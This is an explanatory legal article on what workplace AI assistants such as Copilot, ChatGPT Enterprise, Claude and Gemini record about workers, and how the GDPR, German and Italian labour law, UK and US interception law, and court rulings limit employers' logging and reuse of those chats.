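# Legal limits on logging what workers say to workplace AI assistants

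## What workplace AI assistants record and who holds it

A workplace AI assistant is a chatbot, or a more independent AI system, that an employer supplies to its staff for tasks such as drafting, research and programming. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise and Google's Gemini. All can store what a worker types and what the assistant answers. This stored text and any files the worker attached make up the chat log.

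Several areas of law govern chat logs. Data protection law limits what an employer may do with information about people, communications law restricts the interception of messages, and labour law gives workers and their representatives a say in how the employer monitors them. Most of these rules were developed for telephones, email and cameras. Lawyers now have to apply them to chat logs, and a single log can contain both a worker's question about an illness and the only evidence that an outsider tricked the assistant into opening a confidential file.

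A hypothetical firm has 5,000 workers in Munich, Milan, London and New York, who send its AI assistant an average of 20 prompts each per day. That makes 100,000 prompts a day, or about 25 million over a year of 250 working days, with at least as many answers.

### One prompt and its copies

Suppose a worker in the Milan office opens Copilot Chat, Microsoft's general chatbot for business customers, attaches a letter from a clinic and asks for help with an email requesting shorter hours. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how the system handles the request. The prompt goes first to an orchestrator, a program that passes it between the parts of the system and coordinates safety checks. If the answer needs something from the web, the assistant sends the Bing search engine a few words based on the prompt, without the worker's name or the firm's. A language model then writes the answer.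 Before the worker sees it, the system stores the prompt and answer in Exchange, the firm's mail system, and the clinic letter in the worker's OneDrive, the firm's file store, so the firm already has a copy of all three.

The copy in Exchange sits in a hidden folder of the worker's own mailbox. Microsoft did not design the folder for workers or administrators to open directly, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which find evidence for legal cases. Microsoft warns that the chat history on the worker's screen is "not an accurate reflection" of what the firm has kept. If the worker deletes the conversation about the clinic, it disappears from the screen, but if the firm has set a retention period, the hidden copy stays until that period ends. If the worker resigns, messages under a retention rule move to an inactive mailbox, which remains searchable.

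A separate audit log holds metadata, meaning data about the chat without its text. Microsoft's list of fields includes the user, the time, the application, the model, and every file that the assistant read, created or changed. Some fields are flags, which software puts on chats or actions that appear to need attention. One flag marks a suspected "jailbreak", an attempt to talk the assistant out of its safety rules, and another marks a file that seems to carry hidden instructions aimed at the assistant. To read the chat itself, an investigator has to search the mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog. Metadata can still reveal a lot, because the audit log includes readable file names. A name such as "oncology appointment" can disclose private health information.

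Copilot can also save "memories", facts about a worker that it uses to personalise later answers, and it stores them with the contacts in the worker's mailbox. According to davidrobbins, deleting a chat does not delete a memory drawn from it, and the firm's retention rules do not apply to memories. When Microsoft's meeting assistant takes part in a Teams meeting chat, a hidden copy of the exchange goes into every attendee's mailbox.

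Feedback goes to the vendor. A worker who rates an answer from Gemini inside Gmail or Docs can add a comment and tick a box to share the prompt and the answer, and Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months. A worker can easily send a client's details outside the employer's own store this way without realizing it.

### Who controls the record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it apply to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A chat log under a named work account is personal data. It will often contain personal data about other people too, such as a colleague the worker is complaining about.

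The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The employer is normally the controller for an assistant it provides to staff. Anthropic calls itself a "Processor" of what staff submit to Claude for Work and notes that the customer may export their conversation history. Microsoft is also a processor for Copilot Chat, except for search queries that reach Bing, for which it is a controller. As controller, the employer is responsible for using a recording feature it has no legal right to use, even if the vendor's product offers it.

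What an employer can access depends on the vendor and the subscription. OpenAI offers compliance logs to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. According to its *Compliance API documentation*, these logs include message text, even from "locked" chats that a worker has protected with a PIN. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days. A firm that wants them for longer must download them continuously, which puts another copy in its own systems. On the smaller ChatGPT Business plan, each user has a separate chat history and chooses what to share, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*.

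Workers could easily have got the wrong idea about whether their employers can read their ChatGPT conversations. In an undated article from around 2024, the Mozilla Foundation told readers that a boss "can't pull up your ChatGPT logs", but it also quoted OpenAI's statement that administrators could access an audit log of conversations through a compliance interface. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to online terms, OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms became blunter on May 28, 2026, when they began to state that workspace administrators can view, export and delete workers' conversations.

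Anthropic separates an activity feed, which records who did what and when, from the content of chats. According to Anthropic's training course for administrators, the feed keeps entries for six years, and chats stay by default until somebody deletes them. A firm can retrieve both through the Compliance API, an interface for outside software. Only the customer's "Primary Owner" can switch it on, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. The feed does not include activity from before the API was switched on.

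The products differ most in how they handle deletion. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, when a worker deletes a Claude chat, the interface still shows the employer that the chat existed and when it was deleted, but the text is gone unless the firm exported it earlier. Anthropic clears the text from its own back-end systems within 30 days, though it may keep prompts and answers that break its usage policy for up to two years. Google (2026) announced in June that employers could set retention rules and legal holds (orders to stop deleting records that may matter in a case) for Gemini chats. Under an active hold, a chat that the worker deletes disappears from the worker's view but remains fully visible to the employer's administrators in Vault, Google's tool for archiving and search.

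These arrangements also change quickly. In May 2025, Google (2025) stated that it retained no prompts or answers from Gemini features inside other apps, such as "Help me write" in Gmail. By May 2026, its privacy guide listed a retention period for Gemini in those apps of anywhere from 90 days to indefinitely, depending on what administrators choose. An employer that copied the 2025 statement into its handbook may now be misinforming staff.

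### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using software tools. Besides a chat log, it leaves a record of its actions, such as the commands it ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. Employers can retrieve transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Cowork, its agent for office work. These transcripts contain the worker's prompts, the answers, and each tool call with its result. They also include text the agent reads from files, cut off at 10,000 bytes per entry unless the employer requests more. OpenAI's logs cover similar material. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor that builds on them, lists prompts, responses and tool calls from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

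An agent's log can contain other people's information as well as the worker's own. If a worker in London asks an agent to search a shared folder for one contract, the transcript may fill with pages from other people's files that the worker never opened.

Action records are also less complete than they look. Anthropic's transcripts leave out images, the model's internal reasoning, and anything on the worker's computer that never reached Anthropic's servers. They also leave out Claude Code sessions that a firm runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. If an investigator finds no trace of an action in the transcripts, the agent may still have taken it.

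### Private accounts used at work

Some workers use a personal account instead. Anthropic is then the controller under its *Privacy Policy*, and the employer's administrators have no console for searching those chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* also lets private users choose whether their chats help train its models. Those terms do not cover work accounts.

A private account keeps the vendor's copy out of the employer's hands, but the employer may still see text typed on a company machine, because it controls the laptop and the network. Microsoft's retention rules can extend to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek if the employer has set up a policy that captures content. On company computers running Windows, Microsoft also lets an employer block a worker from pasting data such as credit card numbers into ChatGPT, or show a warning that the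 worker can override.

### Why employers want logs

Security is the most familiar reason for keeping these records. Firms want to know whether staff are pasting secrets into a chatbot and whether outsiders are manipulating it. Record-keeping duties are another reason, and OpenAI markets its compliance tools to finance, healthcare, legal services and government customers on that basis. Lawyers want chats preserved once a dispute begins. Records also support safety monitoring, which means checking AI use for dangerous errors, unauthorised actions by the AI, or serious misuse by people. Monitoring agents often requires both the prompt and the action record, since an action can look harmless until someone compares it with what the worker asked for.

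Employers also want to measure use, if only to find out whether they are paying for unused licences. Counts would be enough for that, but the setup guide for Section's *Anthropic Claude Connector*, a third-party product, tells the customer to create a single key that gives access to both per-user usage summaries and message content. An employer that only wanted to count users can therefore end up able to read their messages.

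Workers probably fear the use of this data to judge their individual performance most. An employer can gradually start doing this without collecting more data or buying or switching on anything new, because times, drafts and prompts already show roughly how long a task took and how much of it the assistant did.

Anthropic advises administrators to set up recording before staff get access, because nobody can fill in the gaps afterwards, and adds that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". This is sound security advice, but a data protection lawyer would first ask what the recording is for, then which records that purpose needs and whether anyone has to read them.

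### Why chats can reveal more than email

A chat log holds the drafts behind a message, while a mailbox mostly holds the version the worker chose to send. If a worker asks an assistant for three versions of a complaint and sends the mildest, the two angrier versions stay in the log. Chats also contain questions that the worker would not have asked any colleague.

The best recent evidence on that last point comes from *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026), which analysed 1,250 interviews about AI use at work. Anthropic's AI, Claude, conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists through crowdwork platforms, and published the transcripts with their consent. The researchers used a language model to classify the transcripts, looking for ways in which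 AI use hid something from the people around the worker. In 38.1% of interviews, it could hide how much effort had gone into a piece of work. In 30.4%, it could hide uncertainty or a gap in knowledge. The worker went along with this second kind of concealment or actively produced it in 93.2% of cases, and resisted it in 1.8%.

A software developer admitted that colleagues swapped AI tips among themselves but "completely hide it from management and our product people". The developer had finished a task in 16 minutes, told the employer nothing and kept the rest of the day for a long weekend. A medical student took questions to an AI tool instead of a senior doctor, describing them as ones "I'm too nervous to ask in real life". If they had used an employer's assistant, the times in the developer's log could have revealed how quickly the task was done, and the student's log would have shown what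 the student did not know.

The percentages include cases in which the worker merely described an activity that could hide uncertainty. Workers named the concealment outright in only 11% of the cases about uncertainty, or around 40 people out of 1,250. Two people who checked the model's labels on 50 transcripts agreed with 83.2% and 85.6% of its judgments. The accounts are self-reported, and Van Nuenen and colleagues caution that telling something to Claude is not equivalent to telling a colleague. They studied interviews, not workplace chat logs, and made no comparison with email. The study therefore shows that people will tell an AI what they keep from their managers, but not how often they do so when their employer runs the assistant.

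Van Nuenen and colleagues attribute the workers' openness to Claude having no stake in their competence and no power to punish them. These workers had agreed to publication, so a record alone was not enough to silence them. An employer's assistant may feel just as neutral, but its log lets someone with power over the worker read the conversation later. The interviews did not test whether workers would confide less if they kept this in mind.

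Search tools can expose more than the messages that match a search. In Microsoft's software, an investigator who searches for a project name can choose to also receive the surrounding conversation, up to 12 hours on either side of each match. If a worker uses one long chat for everything, the investigator may receive a clinic letter along with the budget.

### Four acts and three legal approaches

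"Monitoring" chats covers several acts that the law treats differently. The firm collects the Milan worker's request when the system makes the copy, and keeps it for as long as the copy stays in the mailbox. Review begins when a compliance officer opens the text or a program scans it for signs of misconduct. The firm acts on the record if it then denies the worker a promotion because of what it found.

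The GDPR counts capturing, keeping and sharing a chat all as "processing", but an employer can have a good reason for one and not for another. A firm may well be entitled to keep a chat for a security investigation but not to show it to the worker's line manager. Interception law mainly covers the capture, while employment tribunals tend to see the record later, after a dismissal.

Legal systems also differ in what they require of an employer before it starts logging. In the EU and the UK, data protection law requires the employer to have a recognised legal ground and to collect no more than its purpose requires. In Germany, if the workers of an establishment have elected a works council to represent them, the employer also needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. This is called co-determination. Italy has a comparable rule for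 many monitoring tools, with approval coming from union representatives or the labour inspectorate. New York State relies mainly on notice. A private employer there must tell workers in writing that it monitors their electronic communications, but it does not have to show that the monitoring is necessary.

The invented firm must justify logging and obtain collective consent in Munich and Milan, justify it in London, and give notice in New York. Google lets an administrator set different retention rules for different parts of an organisation, but Claude applies one retention period to the whole organisation. Unless the firm sets up separate organisations in Claude, a period it agrees with the works council in Munich will also apply in New York.

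## Choosing a purpose and a legal ground for each record

Before the invented firm starts logging in Munich, Milan or London, the GDPR or the UK's version of it requires the firm to name a purpose, choose a legal ground, check that it needs the record and weigh its own interest against the workers'. If the risk to workers is high, the firm must also write an impact assessment, which explains why it needs the recording and what harm it could do.

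The firm has to go through these steps separately for each purpose, even where two purposes use the same log. For example, the security team may have good reasons to store text to find leaked passwords, but those reasons do not entitle the finance department to read that text just to count the licences in use.

### Naming the purpose

A useful purpose is narrow enough to test. "Security" is too broad, because almost any record might help with security one day. "Finding passwords that workers paste into the assistant, so that the security team can change them" is better, because the firm can work out which records would reveal a pasted password and how soon it could delete those records.

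The main UK guidance is *Data protection and monitoring workers*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator. The ICO tells employers not to monitor workers "just in case", and to write down why they are monitoring and what they will do with the information. The guidance is not itself law. Under the first version, published in 2023, employers may depart from anything the guidance says they "should" do if they can show that their own approach also complies with the law.

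Workers base their expectations on what managers tolerate as well as on written policy. The ICO describes an employer that bans personal calls but overlooks a few, and concludes that the employer cannot use the ban to justify monitoring. The same would apply to the firm if its handbook restricted the assistant to work questions but managers let people plan their holidays with it.

### Picking a ground

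Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds. Two of them, protecting someone's life and carrying out a public task, rarely help a private employer. That leaves consent, the employment contract, a legal obligation and legitimate interests.

Consent counts as a legal ground only if the worker gives it freely. A worker who needs the assistant for the job, or who fears how a manager will view a refusal, has little freedom to decline an "I agree to monitoring" box on first use. *Know your data protection rights* (2021), a guide from the British trade union Community, quotes the board of EU data protection authorities as calling consent at work "problematic" for this reason. Workers can also withdraw consent, and the employer must make that as easy as giving it. A security log based on consent would therefore have gaps wherever someone had opted out, and the workers with the most to hide would presumably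 opt out first.

Consent can work where workers lose nothing by refusing. The ICO accepts it when an employer wants workers to log in with biometric data but lets anyone use a PIN instead. The firm could also invite staff to donate chats to a study of how they use the assistant, as long as nobody gained or lost by taking part.

The contract ground covers only what the employer needs to carry out its side of the contract. A clause reading "we record all use of AI tools" does not create that need, because the firm can pay its workers, and they can draft their emails, without any recording. The ICO finds it hard to envisage a case where monitoring would qualify, and says that video surveillance to improve productivity does not qualify even when a contract clause announces it. The EU's Court of Justice also read this ground narrowly in joined cases C-17/22 and C-18/22 (discussed in Osborne Clarke's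 *Data analytics, protection and privacy*), asking whether the contract could achieve its main purpose without the processing.

A legal obligation is a stronger ground but usually covers fewer records. If a financial rule requires the firm to keep communications with clients, it can justify keeping the chats it covers but no others. The ICO expects the employer to identify the specific legal provision and does not accept a promise in a commercial contract as a substitute. For the Munich and Milan offices, the obligation must also come from EU or national law, so an American record-keeping rule is not enough.

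Most logging will therefore rest on legitimate interests. The ICO divides this ground into three tests: whether the employer has a legitimate interest, whether the processing is necessary for it, and whether the worker's interests, rights or freedoms override it. Employers rarely fail the first. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the EU Court has accepted even a purely economic interest as legitimate. In that case, C-621/22, a Dutch tennis association had sold its members' details to sponsors. The association still had to show that the sale was necessary, and the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first.

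If an employer relies on legitimate interests, workers also have a right to object for reasons specific to their own situation. The employer can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the worker's interests, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. A worker undergoing cancer treatment who has to use the assistant to write to the company's insurer would have a much better case than one who dislikes being watched.

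The London office can also use a seventh ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which is not among the six on the ICO page. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added it for a short list of purposes that includes detecting and preventing crime. An employer relying on this ground can skip the balancing question, but must still show that it needs the data. The London office could use it to investigate suspected fraud, but not to measure anyone's output.

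### Weighing the worker's interests

Many monitoring plans fail the necessity test, which comes before the balancing test. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer finds that a few remote workers started later than they had recorded on their timesheets, and it responds by giving senior managers access to automatic webcam pictures. It could instead have checked when people logged on and asked them about any discrepancy.

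The balance depends partly on what workers can reasonably expect. In the ICO's example, a miner would expect to wear a tracking device underground, but an office worker would not expect to wear one at a desk. For messages, the best guide to the other factors comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU's Court of Justice.

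The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. A private company asked Bogdan Bărbulescu to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers. According to the judgment, the company monitored his messages on the account and used them to justify dismissing him. The messages included private conversations with his brother and his fiancée, according to the American Society of International Law. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

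The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, disagreed on September 5, 2017. SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017) reports that the judges found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life and correspondence. Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) notes that this reversed an earlier decision by a smaller chamber. The Convention binds states, so the judges were ruling on how the Romanian courts had handled the case. Those courts knew that the employee was aware of the ban on private use, but they had not established whether the company had told him beforehand that it might monitor his messages or read them.

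The judgment sets out factors for national courts to examine, and they translate fairly easily to chats.

| Factor in *Bărbulescu* | What it means for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice of the monitoring in advance? | "For work use only" does not tell workers that someone may read their chats. |
| How far did the monitoring go, and how many people saw the results? | Metadata intrudes less than text, and one worker's chats for a week intrude less than everyone's for a year. |
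| Did the employer have legitimate reasons? | Reading text calls for stronger reasons than counting chats. |
| Could it have used a less intrusive method? | Blocking a pasted password may remove any need to store the prompt. |
| What did the employer do with the results? | Changing a password affects the worker far less than dismissal. |
| Did the worker have adequate safeguards? | Compliance staff should not be able to open the text before the firm has warned workers of that possibility. |

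The National Law Review reports a similar view from the UK regulator on telephone calls: monitoring their content is not usually proportionate.

Article 8 probably protects what a worker types to an assistant, even if an employer argues that writing to a program, unlike Bărbulescu's writing to his family, is not correspondence. The article also protects private life, and in *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007) the same Court had already found a violation where a college monitored an employee's internet use along with her calls and emails. A worker who asks an assistant about a diagnosis reveals at least as much as one who looks it up on a website.

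### Two plans for the invented firm

Suppose the firm wants to keep the text of every chat for a year and have a language model use it to score each worker's productivity. Raising productivity is a legitimate interest, so the plan passes the first test. It is harder to show that the plan is necessary. A worker who sends forty prompts in a day may be fast or may be stuck, and the prompts do not show whether the finished contract or program was any good. The firm could look at the finished work, which it already has. If it wants to know whether the assistant saves time, team-level counts or a study with volunteers would probably answer that with far less intrusion.

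The plan does even worse on the balancing test, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept it. If only one in a thousand of the year's 25 million prompts mentioned the worker's health, a complaint about a manager or something the worker did not know how to do, 25,000 such prompts would be available to a system that affects pay and promotion. The scores could also be wrong in predictable ways. The ICO describes an employer that judges staff by their time in a case management system, although some workers do part of their work outside it because of adjustments. A chat log would similarly miss the work of anyone who prefers to write without the assistant.

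Suppose a firm's software checks each prompt for text that looks like a password or an access key. The firm stores prompts for three days so that its security team can investigate any match, then deletes them. The GDPR's introductory recitals name network security as a legitimate interest. Metadata would not reveal a pasted password, so the firm needs some check of the text.

The storage is harder to justify. If software can block a password before it leaves the worker's computer, as Microsoft's tools can do for credit card numbers, the firm may not need to store anything. It would have to explain why it needs to keep prompts for three days. One plausible reason is that the team needs to check whether a password that got past the block also went into other chats. Even then, the firm should ask whether it could store only the prompts that contain a match.

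The software's error rate also matters a lot. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the firm's 100,000 daily prompts, the security team gets about ten false alarms a day, but at one in 100, people would have to read 1,000 innocent prompts a day for a check that is meant to be automated. This plan should pass if the error rate is low, alerts show only the suspicious string, and the worker faces no consequence beyond a new password.

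Both plans may also capture information about health or union membership, for which the GDPR sets extra conditions.

### Writing the impact assessment

The productivity plan would need an impact assessment before it began. The ICO's examples of high-risk processing include keystroke monitoring and any monitoring that could cause workers financial loss, such as performance management. It is less clear whether the password plan would need one, but it would scan everyone's text, and the ICO advises employers to do an assessment even where they see no specific high risk.

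An impact assessment overlaps with the balancing test but doesn't replace it. The balancing test covers whether the firm needs the data and whether the workers' rights override its interest. The impact assessment also covers the risks of the whole operation and ways to reduce them, as the National Law Review explains. For the Milan worker's request for shorter hours, the firm would trace the clinic letter to the file store and the prompt to the hidden mailbox folder, and find out who can open each. It should also consider other people who appear in chats, such as customers and colleagues.

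The ICO also suggests checking at this stage how easily the system can retrieve one person's data, because workers have a right to ask for theirs. If the firm has a data protection officer, it must seek and record that officer's independent advice. If the firm cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

### National rules and works agreements

German employers have often relied on a national employment rule, or on an agreement with the works council, instead of this reasoning. Article 88 of the GDPR allows countries to adopt "more specific" rules for personal data at work, by law or by collective agreement. But the EU Court has made clear in two rulings that these rules cannot give workers less protection than the GDPR does.

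Case C-34/21 arose after the education minister of the German state of Hesse arranged in 2020 for pupils at home to follow lessons by live video (CJEU, *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education*, 2023). The minister required consent from pupils or their parents but not from teachers, and the teachers' staff council went to court. The minister relied on a Hesse law that allowed employers to process data when necessary for the employment relationship.

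In *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* (2023), the CJEU held that a national rule qualifies under Article 88 only if it adds specific safeguards for workers' dignity and rights, rather than merely repeating the GDPR's general conditions. According to the law firm Wiggin, a national court must still consider whether a rule that fails this test provides a legal basis under another article of the GDPR. The general clause in Germany's federal law on employee data has almost the same wording as the Hesse rule in that case, so the Munich office would be wise to show a ground in Article 6 as well.

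German labour courts had largely given employers and works councils some flexibility to depart from the GDPR in their agreements, according to *European Court of Justice*, a note by the law firm CMS. The EU Court of Justice rejected this on December 19, 2024, in *MK v K GmbH* (case C-65/23). According to LexBlog's summary, these agreements must respect the GDPR's general principles, its list of legal grounds and its rules on sensitive data, and judges can fully review whether they do.

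The case then went back to Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), which had referred it. The claimant worked for a dental technology company (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023), which was testing Workday, a cloud system for personnel records. A works agreement let the company transfer details such as workers' names, start dates and business telephone numbers. FGvW, a German law firm, reports that the company also transferred the claimant's salary, home address, date of birth, marital status, social security number and tax ID.

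The worker sought €3,000 and won €200 on May 8, 2025. According to CMS's German-language note *EuGH*, the court found the transfer to the parent company unnecessary and treated the worker's loss of control over the data as the damage.

The German judges did not need to decide whether the works agreement itself was lawful because, as CMS points out, the claimant limited the claim at the hearing to data that went beyond the agreement. Lawyers sometimes read the judgment more broadly. Orrick's *German Federal Labor Court Grants Damages Under the GDPR* (2025) presents it as a ruling that works agreements alone cannot legitimise processing, a correct principle that comes from the EU Court. If the invented firm agreed with its works council to keep only metadata and then kept text too, the German judgment would apply directly. If the agreement allowed the firm to keep all text for productivity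 scores, a worker would have to rely mainly on *MK v K GmbH*.

The €200 award offered little financial incentive to sue, since the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21* left the claimant to pay all the costs of the first trial and fourteen-fifteenths of the costs of both appeals. Employers have more to fear from many workers bringing the same claim, since 1,000 of them would be owed €200,000, and from regulators, who can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

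### Using a log for something else

Suppose the password plan passes, and six months later the personnel department asks for the same records to see who relies on the assistant most. The firm told workers it was looking for passwords. It may use the records for this new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the worker consents, or a law provides for it. To judge compatibility under the GDPR, the firm considers how closely the purposes are connected, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the worker, and what safeguards exist.

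A performance score does badly on nearly all of these. A leaked password has little to do with how well someone works, and if the worker accepted the scan at all, it was as protection against outsiders. In a similar case, the ICO says that an employer that collects office network data to see whether it has enough desks should not reuse the data for performance management without a new legal ground and a reassessment of necessity. It warns of "function creep", in which such uses widen gradually, and advises employers to review their monitoring regularly.

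Training an AI model on the log raises the same difficulty and adds a practical one. Models can reproduce pieces of their training text, and developers cannot easily remove one worker's chats from a finished model. Even with names deleted, a prompt about a knee operation in a team of six still points to one person, and the GDPR keeps applying as long as somebody could reasonably work out who that is. A vendor that trains its own models on the chats for its own purposes is no longer just a processor and needs a separate legal ground.

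American employers have more freedom, and the sale of Spirit Airlines' internal data shows how they might use it. After the airline shut down in May 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the data with a $10 million bid and intends to use it to train AI. The archive contained about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, but no passenger profiles, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026).

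An investment banker for Spirit told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information, and the deal required that links to individuals be removed. Hong (2026), in *'Adding insult to injury'*, reported that the flight attendants' union filed an objection arguing that the protections did not adequately cover sensitive information. Criticism also came from 121 federal lawmakers.

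*Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google then accepted tighter terms. The company agreed to leave out health data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, must review the de-identified data, and Google promised not to try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, finding that the procedures complied with the applicable data protection laws.

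Workers without a union might well have got less. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that the sale still threatens employees, because someone always finds a way to link the data points once a dataset is copied, licensed or breached. Chats with an assistant could easily be sold the same way. A firm that uses Copilot stores them in its mail system, so a buyer of the mail archive may also get the prompts unless someone removes them.

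In an extract from its brief to the court, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, warned that if employers can sell worker data, they will have a reason to "collect as much data as possible and store it indefinitely" (EPIC, 2026). European data protection law discourages this because employers must justify every record by a present need, and a possible future sale does not count as one.

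*Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Seattle Times*, describes a proposed Worker Data Privacy Act in Washington State. The bill would effectively stop employers from repurposing workplace communications to train their own AI models or anyone else's. Its sponsor, Representative Mary Fosse, complains that state law lets employers treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

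The bill may be far from becoming law. HB 1672, a separate Washington bill on monitoring employees, failed to leave the state's House of Representatives in 2025 and had to be reintroduced in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington advances bills regulating employer use of AI and electronic monitoring*. If the new Act passed, it would be stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because it would ban the sale of even de-identified workplace records, whereas the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data.

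## Checking interception law and telling workers

Even with a legal ground under the GDPR, a firm that copies workers' chats must also comply with interception law, and in some countries a breach is a crime. These rules are modelled on the telephone tap, where a third person listens to two people talking. When a worker asks an AI assistant to soften an email, it is not obvious that the conversation has a second party.

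Interception law applies only if a prompt to a machine counts as a communication. If it does, the employer's position depends largely on whether it is a party to that communication, because a party generally cannot intercept its own conversation. An employer that counts as the other party has a good argument for keeping a copy, but one that is only an intermediary between the worker and the vendor looks more like a third party intercepting the communication.

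### Is a prompt a communication?

In Britain, what a worker says to an AI assistant almost certainly counts as a communication under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which defines the term to include signals that pass between a person and a thing.

In the United States, the Wiretap Act covers messages in transit and the Stored Communications Act covers messages in storage. Both use the same definition of "electronic communication", which includes almost any transfer of writing or data over a network and does not mention a human recipient. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) argues that Congress meant to protect data that people upload for their own use, which would include prompts. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) adds that courts have treated website visits as electronic communications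 for over 20 years, even though a server replies rather than a person. On this view, the assistant's answers are protected too.

Pfefferkorn also cites a federal warrant that sought ChatGPT records under the Stored Communications Act, but concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. The warrant is therefore much weaker evidence than the comparison with websites.

EU law is less clear. Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone except the users from listening to, storing or intercepting communications without the users' consent. But it protects only exchanges between a finite number of parties over a publicly available service. EU telecoms law describes messaging services as connecting persons, and a company can be one side of the exchange if a human being is on the other. A court could therefore treat a chat with a company's assistant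 as a conversation with the company, or it could decide that the worker was using a tool, like a spellchecker. Either way, an assistant that an employer offers only to its own staff is not obviously a publicly available service.

Article 5 applies more clearly to agents that email customers, because those messages travel between people. Member states may let businesses record them as evidence of a transaction or other business communication. The article also generally requires consent before anyone reads information stored on a user's device. That could affect a program that copies what a worker types into a private ChatGPT account on a company laptop. Under the directive, the "subscriber or user" can consent, but it is unclear whose consent is needed when the employer holds the contract and the worker uses the laptop.

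### Private use in Germany

The main risk for the Munich office comes from section 3 of the TDDDG, Germany's statute on privacy in telecommunications and digital services, which requires telecoms providers to keep communications secret. German data protection authorities long held that an employer becomes such a provider if it allows, or even tolerates, private use of its email or internet. Monitoring private messages could then be a crime under section 206 of the Criminal Code, which carries up to five years in prison.

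Support for this view is declining. According to heise online's *Telecommunications secrecy does not apply to private use of company e-mail*, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, now rejects it. The agency reasons that telecoms providers normally charge for their services, whereas an employer supplies a mailbox as a work tool. The data protection authority of North Rhine-Westphalia had already come to the same conclusion, and the law firm Heuking (2024) reports that labour courts in particular had been receptive to it. But vbw's *Privatnutzung von Internet und E-Mail am Arbeitsplatz* (2026), a guide from Bavaria's employers, still warned in January that telecoms secrecy applies if employers allow private use.

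The agency's reasoning should also cover an AI assistant, since the firm does not charge staff for that either. However, a regulator's opinion does not bind a criminal court. The Munich office could ban private use, but the ban would help only if managers enforced it, and enforcement might drive workers to private accounts. The firm would do better to assume that some chats will be private and restrict who can open them, because the GDPR applies whether or not telecoms secrecy does.

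### What Britain allows businesses to monitor

British law protects messages for longer than American law does. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, interception includes making a message available to someone other than the sender or recipient while the system stores it, before or after transmission. A compliance officer in London who opens the hidden copy of a chat months later could therefore be intercepting it. An employer that controls a private telecoms system does not commit the criminal offence by intercepting messages on it, but the sender or recipient may be able to sue.

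Interception is lawful if both sender and recipient consent, but this rule is hard to apply when the recipient is a language model. Most employers would rely instead on regulations made in 2018 for business monitoring. These let a business intercept messages on its own system to establish facts, check compliance with rules, detect crime or unauthorised use, keep the system working, or check the standards staff achieve. The messages must be relevant to the business, and the business must make all reasonable efforts to tell everyone who may use the system that it may intercept their messages.

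The password plan easily fits these purposes. The plan to score productivity also fits them, at least nominally, because it concerns the standards staff achieve, but it would still fail under the UK GDPR.

The regulations are less certain to cover an assistant that runs on a vendor's servers, because they were written for systems that the business controls. That control was easy to show for an office telephone exchange. The London office has a good argument that it controls its own Microsoft account, but its legal position would be stronger if workers had also agreed to the recording.

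### Consent and storage under US federal law

The federal Wiretap Act allows interception if one party consents beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. New York also requires only one party's consent. A worker's knowing agreement to be recorded can therefore resolve most of the firm's legal problem in its New York office, but it would help little in Munich, because the GDPR has stricter requirements for consent.

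An employer might also argue that it intercepts nothing because it reads chats only after the system has stored them. Courts generally require interception to happen during transmission. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), an airline executive used other pilots' names to get into a pilot's private website, and the appeals court found no interception because the executive read stored pages. But in *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), another appeals court upheld the conviction of a tax officer who secretly set a supervisor's email program to forward copies of incoming messages. The court treated this as interception because the messages were copied immediately.

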